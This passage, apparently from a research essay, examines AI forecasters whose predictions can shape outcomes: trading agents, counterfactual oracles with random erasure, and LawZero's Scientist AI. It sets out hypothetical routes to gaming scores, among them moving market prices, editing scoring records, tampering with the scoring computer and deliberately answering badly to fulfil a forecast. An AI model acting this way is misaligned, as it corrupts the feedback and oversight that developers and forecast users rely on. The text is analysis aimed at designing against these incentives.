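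Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded models for matching current Polymarket prices, rather than outcomes, on 512 heavily traded questions, because a single outcome is a noisy test of a forecast. Levy's models could not trade, so they could not move the prices. If a developer gave the same reward to an agent with a trading account and read the prices after it had traded, the agent could raise its score by buying contracts until the price matched its forecast.

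### Agents that trade

Some AI agents have trading accounts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which trades real money on Polymarket and had made $53.92 over 20 predictions. In a replay of its archived decisions, its 42 trades returned 15.9% on the money staked, while betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Both approaches used the same forecasts, which were not good (their average Brier score was −0.329), so the difference came from choosing and sizing the bets.

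A conventional program, separate from the language model, checks each of Raven-Agent's orders against five limits that protect the account's money. They cap the size of a trade, the total amount at risk, the amount bet on one event, the loss on a position and the fall in the account's value. The program also rejects any contract that isn't on an approved list, so the developers could leave out contracts on events the agent can influence.

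Raven-Agent doesn't learn from its profits because the researchers kept its forecaster fixed. They consider large-scale training on live prediction markets infeasible, since every experiment would cost real money. However, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, cite a 2025 project that trained a language model on trading rewards, and point out that the market's payoff rule then becomes the model's reward. They argue that exchanges should not list contracts that create incentives to cause the event.

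In early 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for *Prediction Arena*. After 57 days, the models had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Nobody retrained them, but each model's instructions included a summary of its own winning and losing patterns, so it could have repeated any method that made money. The models could only search, take notes and trade.

Zhang and colleagues say the positions were too small to move prices. That is probably true of the busiest markets, but they also report that orders often failed because nobody would trade at the stated price. This suggests that some markets were thin, and a small order can move the price in such a market. Their choice of questions created a clearer conflict, because one of the 29 market series was about AI model rankings and the traders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

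### How much influence they have

None of these projects reports an agent that changed an event, a record or a price to improve its score. More broadly, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* concludes that existing evaluations do not yet establish that AI forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. The rest of this section therefore describes what could happen.

A search-only agent that forecasts tomorrow's temperature has almost no influence on the outcome. FutureWorld's model runs at least 2,000 searches a night (500 questions, four attempts each). These could in principle affect a question about trending search terms, but they are too few to matter to a popular ranking.

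Even a small influence can affect a score. If an agent raises an event's probability from *p* to *p* + *δ* and reports the new value, its expected Brier score improves by *δ*(2*p* − 1) + *δ*². Adding one percentage point to an even-odds event improves the score by only 0.0001, but adding one to an 80% event improves it by 0.0061, three times the gap between Afifi and colleagues' model and Claude Opus 4.5. An agent would need that much influence on the average question to improve its overall score by the same amount, and no search-only agent has that much.

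Publishing the forecasts is the simplest way to increase their influence, and it doesn't require giving the model new tools. If a news site reports that a model expects a fuel shortage, readers may fill their tanks and help cause one.

An agent with a market position stands to make money from the event, and its trades may also influence other forecasters by moving the price. Afifi and colleagues found that models' forecasts converged on the market price when the models could see it. FutureWorld lets its models read prediction-market sites. A trader who moved a price could therefore shift the forecasts of AI models that read it, and people who trusted those forecasts might act on them.

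An agent with tools that write to the web may be able to change the record used to score its forecasts. A false record has to last only until it is read. In the Myrnohrad case, 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the false advance vanished from the map after the bet had resolved. FutureWorld looks up each answer at a scheduled time the next evening, and EvoForesight's evaluation uses the AI agent Codex to find the outcome on the open web. An agent that could edit the right page at the right time could mislead either system.

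Many copies of one model can together have an effect that a single copy can't. Copies tend to give similar answers, so Chen, Peng and colleagues would count agreement among them as one source. They also cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If a million copies give the same advice, each one's share of the effect is too small for training on individual answers to reward it much. But if a developer compares models by their forecasting records after release, each model would get credit for the combined effect of all its copies.

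### Which questions to keep

A question can be harmless for one agent and unsuitable for another. The table shows which questions from these projects, plus the fuel example, suit a search-only model whose forecasts nobody reads, and which suit an agent with more influence.

| Question | Search-only model, unread forecasts | Agent with more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's high in Dallas | Keep | Keep, unless it can reach the sensor or the record |
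| Shimizu S-Pulse against V-Varen Nagasaki | Keep | Exclude if either club uses it to pick the team |
| The price of hogs in China | Keep | Exclude if it advises many farmers on when to sell |
| A visit by Trump to North Korea by April 30 | Keep | Exclude if officials use it to plan the trip |
| Words Google will use on its earnings call | Keep | Exclude if it helps to write the script |
| Which AI model ranks highest | Keep if it is not in the ranking | Exclude if it is |
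| A past question about a Trump–Iran meeting | Keep | Keep |
| A fuel shortage next week | Keep | Score differently if the public will read the forecast |

The earnings-call question comes from FutureWorld's benchmark and has 22 options, including "YouTube", "TikTok" and "Anthropic". As with a mention contract, anyone who works on the script could easily rig it. A small research model has no access to the script, so dropping the question for every model would waste it.

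The ranking question needs to be excluded even if nobody sees the forecast, because a ranked model affects its position through its ordinary work for users. It could forecast that it will lose and then answer badly to make the forecast come true, like a candidate who bets against themselves and withdraws.

With the fuel shortage, by contrast, the published forecast itself influences the outcome, and the public may need it too much for the developer to drop the question. The developer could instead use erasure, scoring the model only on forecasts that nobody reads, or reward the quality of the research rather than the outcome. A grader could give credit for checking fuel stocks and delivery schedules, and the model would gain nothing if a shortage followed.

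Echo, a system from UniPat AI, already trains on live questions this way, using a rubric, a list of criteria for good forecasting work. Han and colleagues object that this leaves a gap between the reward and the real aim of being right. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* credits rubrics with faster and clearer feedback than outcomes give, but considers writing good criteria for forecasting an open problem. A model trained on a poor rubric could learn to produce research that looks thorough to the grader without forecasting any better.

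## The counterfactual oracle: scoring only answers nobody reads

Developers can reward a model for accurate forecasts of a fuel shortage, without rewarding it for causing one, by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In their design, called the counterfactual oracle, the best-scoring answer is the one that would be correct if nobody saw it.

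### How erasure works

The oracle receives a question, such as what profit a company will report next quarter, and its answer goes into sealed storage. A random draw then decides whether people see it. Perhaps 99 times in 100, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle gets no score. In the remaining cases, called erasure events, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the company to report, and has a simple program score the answer against the result. Only these scores train the oracle.

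Let *E* be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*(*a*, *Y*) be the score for answer *a* when the outcome is *Y*. The reward is

*E* × *S*(*a*, *Y*)

If erasure has probability *ε*, the expected reward is *ε* times the expected score given erasure. The oracle can't change *ε*, so it does best by maximising the expected score given erasure. With squared error as the penalty, that expected score is

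−(*a* − *m*)² − *v*

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the profit when nobody has read the answer. An unread answer can't move either of them, so the oracle can improve its score only by bringing *a* closer to *m*. The best answer is therefore the expected profit given erasure. For a yes-or-no question with a Brier score, *m* is the probability of the event given erasure and *v* is *m*(1 − *m*).

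*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

The argument fails if the oracle can affect which answers the draw erases. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so going unscored is the best possible result, and an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by keeping its hardest questions from being scored. Surgeons do something similar when they decline high-risk patients. The answers to be scored are therefore chosen purely at random, after the oracle has answered and regardless of what it said.

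Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a closely related idea counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he points out that choosing the scored questions unpredictably also gives a guarantee about the answers people do read. The oracle can't tell which questions will be scored when it answers, so it can't behave well only on those. A developer who scores a batch of private forecasts and then releases the model has no such guarantee, because the world may change after the batch or the model may have learned patterns that held only within it. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) describes erasure similarly, as randomly choosing which questions to train on while the model is in use.

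Erasure removes only the influence that works through readers. An oracle with web access could edit a page before the draw, and hiding its answer afterwards wouldn't undo the edit. The design therefore suits systems that can only answer questions.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke simulated the design with 26 companies. With no published forecast, the companies' profits were 0, 1, 2, up to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 0.7 times this baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast, so a higher forecast brought a higher profit.

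For the company with a baseline of 6, profit after an erasure is 6, so the oracle's best answer is 6. When people read that answer, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. The self-consistent forecast *q* satisfies *q* = 4.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives 10.5. An oracle scored on published answers would do best by reporting 10.5, which would raise the profit to 10.5. The same arithmetic applies to a company's losses, where raising the number does harm.

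The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy. For a company with baseline *b*, the published forecast is *b*, the profit is 1.3*b*, and the error is 0.3*b*. The average of *b*² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error on published answers is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. (This figure is calculated from the formula, not reported by Armstrong and O'Rorke.) The typical error is therefore about 4.4, compared with an average baseline of 12.5. More training can't reduce this error, because the oracle never trains on published answers.

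### The cost in data

At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. A system that asked 500 questions a day, as FutureWorld does, would need 200 days, compared with two days if every answer counted. Raising the rate to 10% cuts the number of questions to 10,000, but readers then lose one answer in ten. This trade-off arises when people want to use a model while it is still learning. A research project whose forecasts nobody reads doesn't face it, because its erasure rate is in effect 100%.

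*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the world model the system uses to choose them. Real users still receive every answer, but the system never observes what follows an actual erasure, so the quality of its answers depends on how accurately it models a world without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly proposes asking for the probability of an event assuming the system immediately deletes its answer. It warns that if such an assumption contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid.

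Medical researchers have studied the downsides of real erasures in more detail, because hospitals have a similar problem. Doctors use a risk score called ASPRE to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but is slightly risky itself, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. If statisticians later refit the score on all patients, the women who took aspirin because of a high score will appear to have been at low risk all along, and the new score will underestimate the danger to women like them.

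Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from a randomly chosen group, who receive the usual care, and refitting the model only on them. They write the total cost for *N* patients as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *n* is the number of patients without a score, *k*₁ is the average cost for each of them, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model fitted on *n* people. Withholding more scores improves the model for everyone else but leaves more patients without help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if *n* is chosen well, the total cost grows no faster than *N* to the power 2/3, so a population a thousand times larger has only about a hundred times the cost. If the hospital never updates the score, or refits it on everyone,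 the cost grows at least in proportion to *N*. An oracle with many users could probably also use a low erasure rate, since a small share of its questions would provide enough data.

Withholding some patients' scores helps keep the model accurate for everyone else, but it may harm those patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, note that asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but produce an unrepresentative group, and so a worse model. Random selection avoids that bias, but only if doctors withhold the scores without asking. In some cases, they argue, the possible harm is too great even with consent. Withholding a prediction of tooth decay is easier to defend than withholding one of pre-eclampsia. An oracle's users would have to make the same distinction, and they should not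 withhold a hurricane warning to improve next year's forecasts.

### Leaks through other answers

Doctors who use a risk score every day may learn which patients it rates as high-risk and treat similar patients the same way, even when the system withholds the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only patients without scores. An oracle's hidden answers can leak in similar ways.

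The simplest leak occurs when a user repeats a question after its answer is erased. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people will probably want answers to all their questions and will repeat the ones that get no reply, perhaps in different words. Suppose the draw erases an answer about the baseline-6 company, and the user asks a second oracle, which answers 6. The user publishes that answer, the profit rises to 7.8, and the first oracle's training now favours 7.8. If users do this after every erasure, and the second oracle learns the same way, both oracles' answers climb towards 10.5, as if the developer had scored published answers.

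A developer can forbid repeat questions until the outcome is known, but the ban has to catch rephrased questions and can't stop anyone from using another company's oracle. Another option is to score an answer only if the draw also erased every repeat. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, three in a row would be erased only once in a million times, so there would be almost no data, and people who had lost all three answers might behave oddly. It would be more practical to make a single draw for each topic and, if the draw calls for erasure, hide every answer on that topic until the outcome is known.

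Several oracles can cause the same problem without anyone asking twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but people do read the other one. In the example of the 26 companies, if one oracle publishes 6 and readers respond to it alone, the other oracle's best answer is 7.8. The best answer to 7.8 is 8.88, and the sequence continues towards 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. The oracles arrive there together even though neither gains from its own influence. If a question had several self-consistent forecasts, they would reach one that nobody had chosen.

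Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this requires oracles to predict a world where no oracles can exist, and that nobody currently knows how to train them to do so. A comment on Wei Dai's post suggests a more modest remedy, in which developers share one random draw so that all their answers disappear together. With separate draws at 1%, both companies' answers would disappear on only one question in 10,000, whereas a shared draw keeps the rate at 1%. Getting competitors to agree would be difficult, because a company that kept publishing while the others were silent would have all the readers.

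### An oracle that cares about later questions

The derivation of the best answer assumes that each question is a separate episode. Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, specifies that the oracle runs on one question, receives its reward before the episode ends, gets no other questions in the meantime, and has no motive beyond that episode.

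Erasure does little to restrain an oracle that maximizes its total score over many questions. Its answers usually reach readers, so it could distort one slightly to influence events so that later questions are easier to answer. It might lose a little on the current question and gain more later.

Whether training would produce such an oracle is disputed. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Christiano replied that most commonly used learning algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. A commenter had proposed as a counterexample an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails a question and leaves them alone when it succeeds. After a long run, the surviving model would be one that succeeds on every later question, which it could do by making those questions easier. Christiano answered that such an algorithm isn't really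 episodic, because it rewards total performance. But developers do something similar when they compare finished models and keep the one with the best record over many months.

Ordinary training could also produce a far-sighted oracle by accident, because such an oracle might score as well as a short-sighted one as long as its answers didn't affect later questions. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that short-sighted oracles are the default, but add that current methods can't guarantee or test this. A developer can at least avoid making the problem worse by giving all versions the same questions and choosing between them only on their erased answers.

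### Questions that need someone to act

If a charity asks the oracle which project to fund and the draw erases the answer, nobody acts on the recommendation and there may be no result to score. Armstrong's *Contest* suggests committing to a fallback in advance. The charity asks which team would most consistently do better than a randomly chosen rival. If the answer is erased, it funds two randomly chosen teams for a year and compares them.

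Armstrong's example has a million candidate projects, so a random pair would almost never include the oracle's favourite. The charity could instead ask for a forecast for every team and score the forecasts for whichever two receive money. It would also have to keep its promise and spend a year's funding on randomly chosen teams. That may be acceptable for a small grant programme, but a government could hardly choose a war strategy at random to test a forecast.

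According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best entries for the counterfactual oracle proposed a less wasteful fallback, in which people do the work themselves. Wei Dai, whose entries Armstrong judged the most useful of these, suggested asking the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI research forum over some future period. After an erasure, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction matches the posts that readers ranked highest. With a 1% erasure rate, people would read the oracle's version the other 99% of the time and get the ideas early.

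### The automatic scorer

Scoring Wei Dai's forum question requires a machine-learning model to judge how similar two posts are, and an oracle might find a text that fools the model. A program that subtracts a forecast from a profit figure gives an oracle much less to exploit. Wei Dai originally argued that if only a secure program of this kind receives the answer before scoring, the oracle cannot cheat.

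Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the program still runs on a physical computer, which a capable enough system might tamper with. Wei Dai accepted much of this and changed the post. An oracle could learn to reduce the actual gap between its answer and the result, or to reduce the number the computer records. The two kinds of oracle would behave identically in training until the second kind found a way to alter the number, so a developer can't tell from good scores which kind they have. A commenter replied that ordinary training wouldn't select for such tampering, and that the real question is what goals a model acquires in training.

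The danger is probably remote with today's question-answering models and a one-line scoring program. It grows with the model's abilities and its access to other systems, and erasure does not reduce it. The result the oracle must predict is also vulnerable. Wei Dai describes an oracle that predicts a hostile government or AI system will take control of its scoring, and so gives answers that suit the new controller.

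### An answer about the wrong world

Even if all of this works, the oracle describes a situation its readers aren't in. Armstrong's *Contest* concedes that the answer is about "another world, that we don't inhabit". *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this the main objection. Someone who asks what will happen "assuming I never learn this answer", and then reads the answer, has made the assumption false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the forecast doesn't describe the world they are in. For example, an investor who reads that the baseline-6 company will earn 6 should expect it to earn 7.8.

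Some decisions require a prediction of what would happen if nobody used the prediction. A doctor choosing a treatment, for example, needs to know the patient's risk if nobody uses the score to guide care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-consistent score might settle at 30%, because a score of 30% leads to mild treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. That score is accurate, but the patient would have been better off if the doctor had seen 50%.

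Heitzig's objection is strongest when the reader needs to know what will actually happen. Correcting the forecast afterwards is hard because readers respond to the correction too. If the investor's newspaper replaces 6 with 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88. Repeated corrections settle only at 10.5, where the forecast and the profit match. Some questions have several such self-consistent forecasts, and someone has to choose between them.

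In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, suppose that the probability of a run is 0.3 without any forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.3, and by their formula, publishing that forecast lowers the probability to 0.246. The published forecast is therefore wrong by about five percentage points, but the oracle's training gave it no reason to favour a run, whereas an oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by nearly guaranteeing one. For the bank's customers, avoiding that incentive seems worth the error, though the error would be larger where readers reacted more strongly. Heitzig would let the forecast influence the outcome but leave the oracle no choice about what to report, by having a fixed rule determine a set of probabilities for it to publish.

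A counterfactual answer can also cause unintended harm, since people still read it and react. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking a second copy of the system whether revealing the answer would cause harm. Because this check doesn't change the prediction, users could withhold a dangerous forecast without training the forecaster to produce a more convenient one. They would still have to leave the random draw alone and score only the answers it erased. If answers withheld for safety also counted, the content of the oracle's answers would again affect which questions it was scored on.

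### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits the answers instead of the rewards. People read every answer and every answer is scored, but the oracle has to choose from a short list. It can still influence events. For example, an oracle that may answer only "run" or "no run" can start a bank run by answering "run". But it can't write a long message that persuades its readers to do something they had never considered, and its users can leave any answer they consider dangerous off the list.

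This works best when any answer on the list would be acceptable. In Armstrong's version of the funding question, the oracle names a team, the charity picks a rival at random and funds both, and the oracle gets a reward if its team does better. Every question produces a score, so there is no need to wait for erasures. The named team may do better partly because the oracle named it. If so, the result is a poor measure of the oracle's judgment, but the charity may not mind if the work is good.

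Users who want longer answers can split a question between oracles. Two oracles that each choose among 32 options (five bits) can together pick out one of 1,024 answers. But if nobody can check either half until both have arrived, the halves could combine into a message that neither oracle could have sent alone. The method is therefore safest for questions that break into small parts, each of which people can check before asking for the next.

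## Scientist AI: training that never rewards consequences

A counterfactual oracle keeps learning from new events, but only answers that nobody reads count towards its score. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, goes further by preventing anything that happens after a model's release from affecting that model's training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Bengio and colleagues outlined the design in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and formalized it mathematically in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

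The main component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor influencing the outcome with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player can be right by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game. LawZero wants a training process that never rewards a predictor for making its own forecasts come true, and calls this property consequence invariance.

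### A fixed dataset and a single target

Before training, the developers freeze the dataset. They enter most material as claims, each with a source and a date, and enter only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts. If the dataset includes a thousand web pages claiming the Earth is flat, the Predictor therefore learns about the people who write such pages. LawZero hopes this labelling will also keep the Predictor from imitating the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

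The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining starting beliefs (the prior) with the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and both possibilities start out equally likely. After three heads in a row, the correct probability is 0.85 that the coin is biased and 0.84 that the next toss lands heads, regardless of how people respond to those answers.

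*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires a training formula whose error is zero only when the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question. Nobody can compute that posterior for questions about the whole world, so a real Predictor can only approximate it. Even the exact posterior can be wrong if the data are poor. In the paper, an honest Predictor is one that reports this posterior as well as it can, not one that is always right.

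Requirement 3.36 forbids favouring one predictor over another for the effects its answers have once people use them, whether those effects are real, simulated, forecast or merely hoped for. It applies to the training formula, the rule for updating parameters and the rule for choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of the model). A developer who kept the checkpoint that seemed least likely to cause a bank run would break the requirement, even with good intentions. So would one who kept the checkpoint with the most accurate forecasts after release, since a predictor can become accurate by influencing the outcomes it forecasts.

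Training on questions that resolved long ago comes close to meeting the requirement already, while daily rewards from live events do not meet it.

### Forecasting consequences without a reward for them

Users can still ask the Predictor about consequences, including those of its own answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training questions about how likely an event would be if the system answered *q*, for many values of *q*. In the earlier bank example, the Predictor should learn that a run has probability 0.1 after a forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 after a forecast of 0.9.

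These questions treat the forecast as if someone had set it from outside. Ordinarily, a forecast of 0.9 would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If someone sets the forecast to 0.9, it is not evidence of the bank's earlier condition, and it can only affect what happens to the bank afterward.

One way to arrange the training is to split the questions into two groups. The total error is then

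*J*₁(*Q*₁; *D*) + *J*₂(*Q*₂; sg(*Q*₁))

Here *D* is the fixed dataset, *Q*₁ is the Predictor's estimates about the past and how the world works, and *Q*₂ is its estimates about the future. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training algorithm treat a quantity as a fixed number. The Predictor might learn from the old records how depositors react to alarming news, and the second term trains it to apply that knowledge to next month's forecast. The stop-gradient ensures that only the records can change the Predictor's estimates about depositors. Without it, training could also reduce the second term by changing those estimates.

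The split assumes that the future works the way the past did, and the researchers have not shown that it satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating "what if you had answered *q*" questions an open problem. For example, a newspaper publishes only one forecast about a given bank, so its archive shows what followed that forecast but not what would have followed a different one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests creating toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the data.

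Once training is over, ordinary code called the scaffold decides what to publish, and it may take consequences into account. In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 55%. The scaffold then compares how likely harm would be if the user saw that number with how likely it would be if the user saw nothing. If publishing would raise the risk too much, the scaffold withholds the prediction. The results of this check, called the guardrail, are never used in training, so the Predictor cannot learn to word its answers to get past it.

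### Shuffling the future

Requirement 3.36 is a rule about what developers put into a training program. The researchers also give a mathematical definition, which relabels possible futures by swapping ones that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if the swap makes no difference to how it proceeds, so that each change to the Predictor is exactly as likely as the relabelled change would be after the swap. A training formula that rewarded causing heads instead of tails would fail this test, because swapping heads and tails would change which outcome it rewarded.

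The definition applies to the training process because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors by accident. Both the exact posterior and a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything satisfy the definition, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy.

The researchers illustrate the definition with a random walk. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of a step up equals the published forecast but always stays between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster can therefore steer the counter to 10 using only correct forecasts, by publishing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The counter gets there in 20 steps on average and then stays close. If published forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the forecaster would score higher for this (−0.1875 a step) than for publishing 1/2 (−0.25).

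The mirror-image world swaps up and down everywhere, including in the published forecasts. If the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely, the two worlds are equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give a step up from 5 the same probability as a step down from −5, and must give a step up from 0 a probability of 1/2. The table shows how four strategies do on this test.

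| Strategy | Forecast of a step up at −5 | At 0 | At 5 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Steer towards 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steer towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Steer towards 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

The test catches the forecaster that aims for 10 but misses one that aims for 0, because mirroring leaves 0 unchanged, a gap the researchers acknowledge. The last strategy also passes, and it makes most steps easier to predict, so this symmetry doesn't rule out a general preference for predictable outcomes. Training on a fixed dataset gives a predictor no incentive to adopt either strategy, but if one arose by accident, the definition would not count it as a violation.

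In a second version the counter moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is special, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour any of them. The protection the definition gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the researchers do not analyse. War and peace, for instance, differ in so many ways that it may be impossible to exchange them by swapping equally likely futures.

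The prior also matters. If it included the assumption that published forecasts would push the counter towards 10, a predictor that pushed it there would match the posterior and pass.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then groups all possible Predictors by their training error and gives

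probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, but its result depends on the two numbers, which nobody can compute directly. The researchers argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% probability and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

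The researchers offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a trained model's mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that encouraging people to drop their friends is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages. The researchers concede that their estimate of rarity can be badly wrong if the harmful errors are of a kind that Predictors make easily.

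Consequence invariance is a good reason to expect a small *C*, because training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous and so could favour them only by accident. The theorem, however, assumes that a limit exists. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on a related safety bound by Bengio and colleagues, asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming its conclusion. The question applies here too, since assuming that training does not favour dangerous Predictors comes close to assuming that it is unlikely to produce one.

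The claim that the deployed system is safe also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe if used behind the guardrail. It might not be if the data contained too little about a hazard, or if someone had chosen the data or the prior to steer events. The theorem does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several Predictors that influence one another, or agents that use a Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

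The researchers also admit that the formal property is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", that is, from a model's answers alone. To show a violation, a tester would have to find a swap of equally likely futures that the Predictor treats differently. Requirement 3.36 is easier to check, because a reviewer can read the training code and the records of how the developers chose between checkpoints.

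### When several answers are self-consistent

Even if the Predictor is not rewarded for the consequences of its forecasts, the scaffold still has to publish a number. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls for a self-consistent forecast, meaning one the Predictor would still give after its publication. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, that forecast is 10.5, the same one that an oracle scored on its published answers would choose. The Predictor gains nothing from it, but it affects the company exactly as the oracle's forecast would. If the forecast were a loss, publishing it would deepen the loss, unless the designers had listed such losses as a harm for the guardrail to prevent.

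For the bank, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The researchers have the scaffold choose among them using explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. That criterion would select 0.1 and probably save the bank. If no forecast is self-consistent, as in the Covid example, the scaffold can publish the one that is closest to self-consistent.

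A preference for less harm works when people agree on what harm is. If an election had two self-consistent forecasts, each with a different winner, the scaffold's designers would be choosing the winner by applying that preference. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits to the least about the future.

Heitzig turns that idea into a precise procedure. The example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 discourages everyone enough to make that forecast correct, and announcing 0.9 encourages them enough to do the same. A forecast of 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable, because announcing a slightly different number would move the probability away from 0.8. A system with hidden preferences could therefore pick whichever of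 the three it liked and still be accurate.

Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence the founder and tries to remove the oracle's choice of answer. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly those that could come about if readers acted on some part of it. A weaker condition, that the resulting probability falls within the set, would still leave the oracle a choice, because the single values 0.1 and 0.9 would each satisfy it. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" would also satisfy it.

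The procedure starts with a set containing only the baseline, which is the probability of success if the oracle declines to answer. In Heitzig's worked version this is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lead to a probability of 0.31, so the procedure adds 0.31 to the set. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing both values would lead to 0.27, so it adds these too. It continues until announcing any part of the set would lead only to probabilities already in the set. Because adding a value can only add possible reactions, a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is one smallest set of this kind.

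For the founder, the smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated values up to 0.4. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is below 0.8 and reactions tend to lower the probability from there. In simpler cases, where a higher forecast never lowers the probability and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it would, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the forecast that repeated corrections would reach. For the bank, with a baseline of 0.3, that would be 0.1 to 0.3.

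Neutrality can greatly reduce the founder's chance of success. By Heitzig's formula, publishing the smallest set gives her a 22% chance, whereas announcing 0.9 would have given her 90%. Heitzig also defines an even-handed version that includes every self-consistent forecast. It runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to be very informative, and publishing it gives her a chance of about 41%. She could still decide to act on the top of that range, and the choice would then be hers and her investors'.

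Heitzig leaves open which of the two versions is better, so people have to decide. They can do so once, in public, before anyone asks about a particular startup, which leaves much less room for favouritism than choosing a number each time.

### Later datasets

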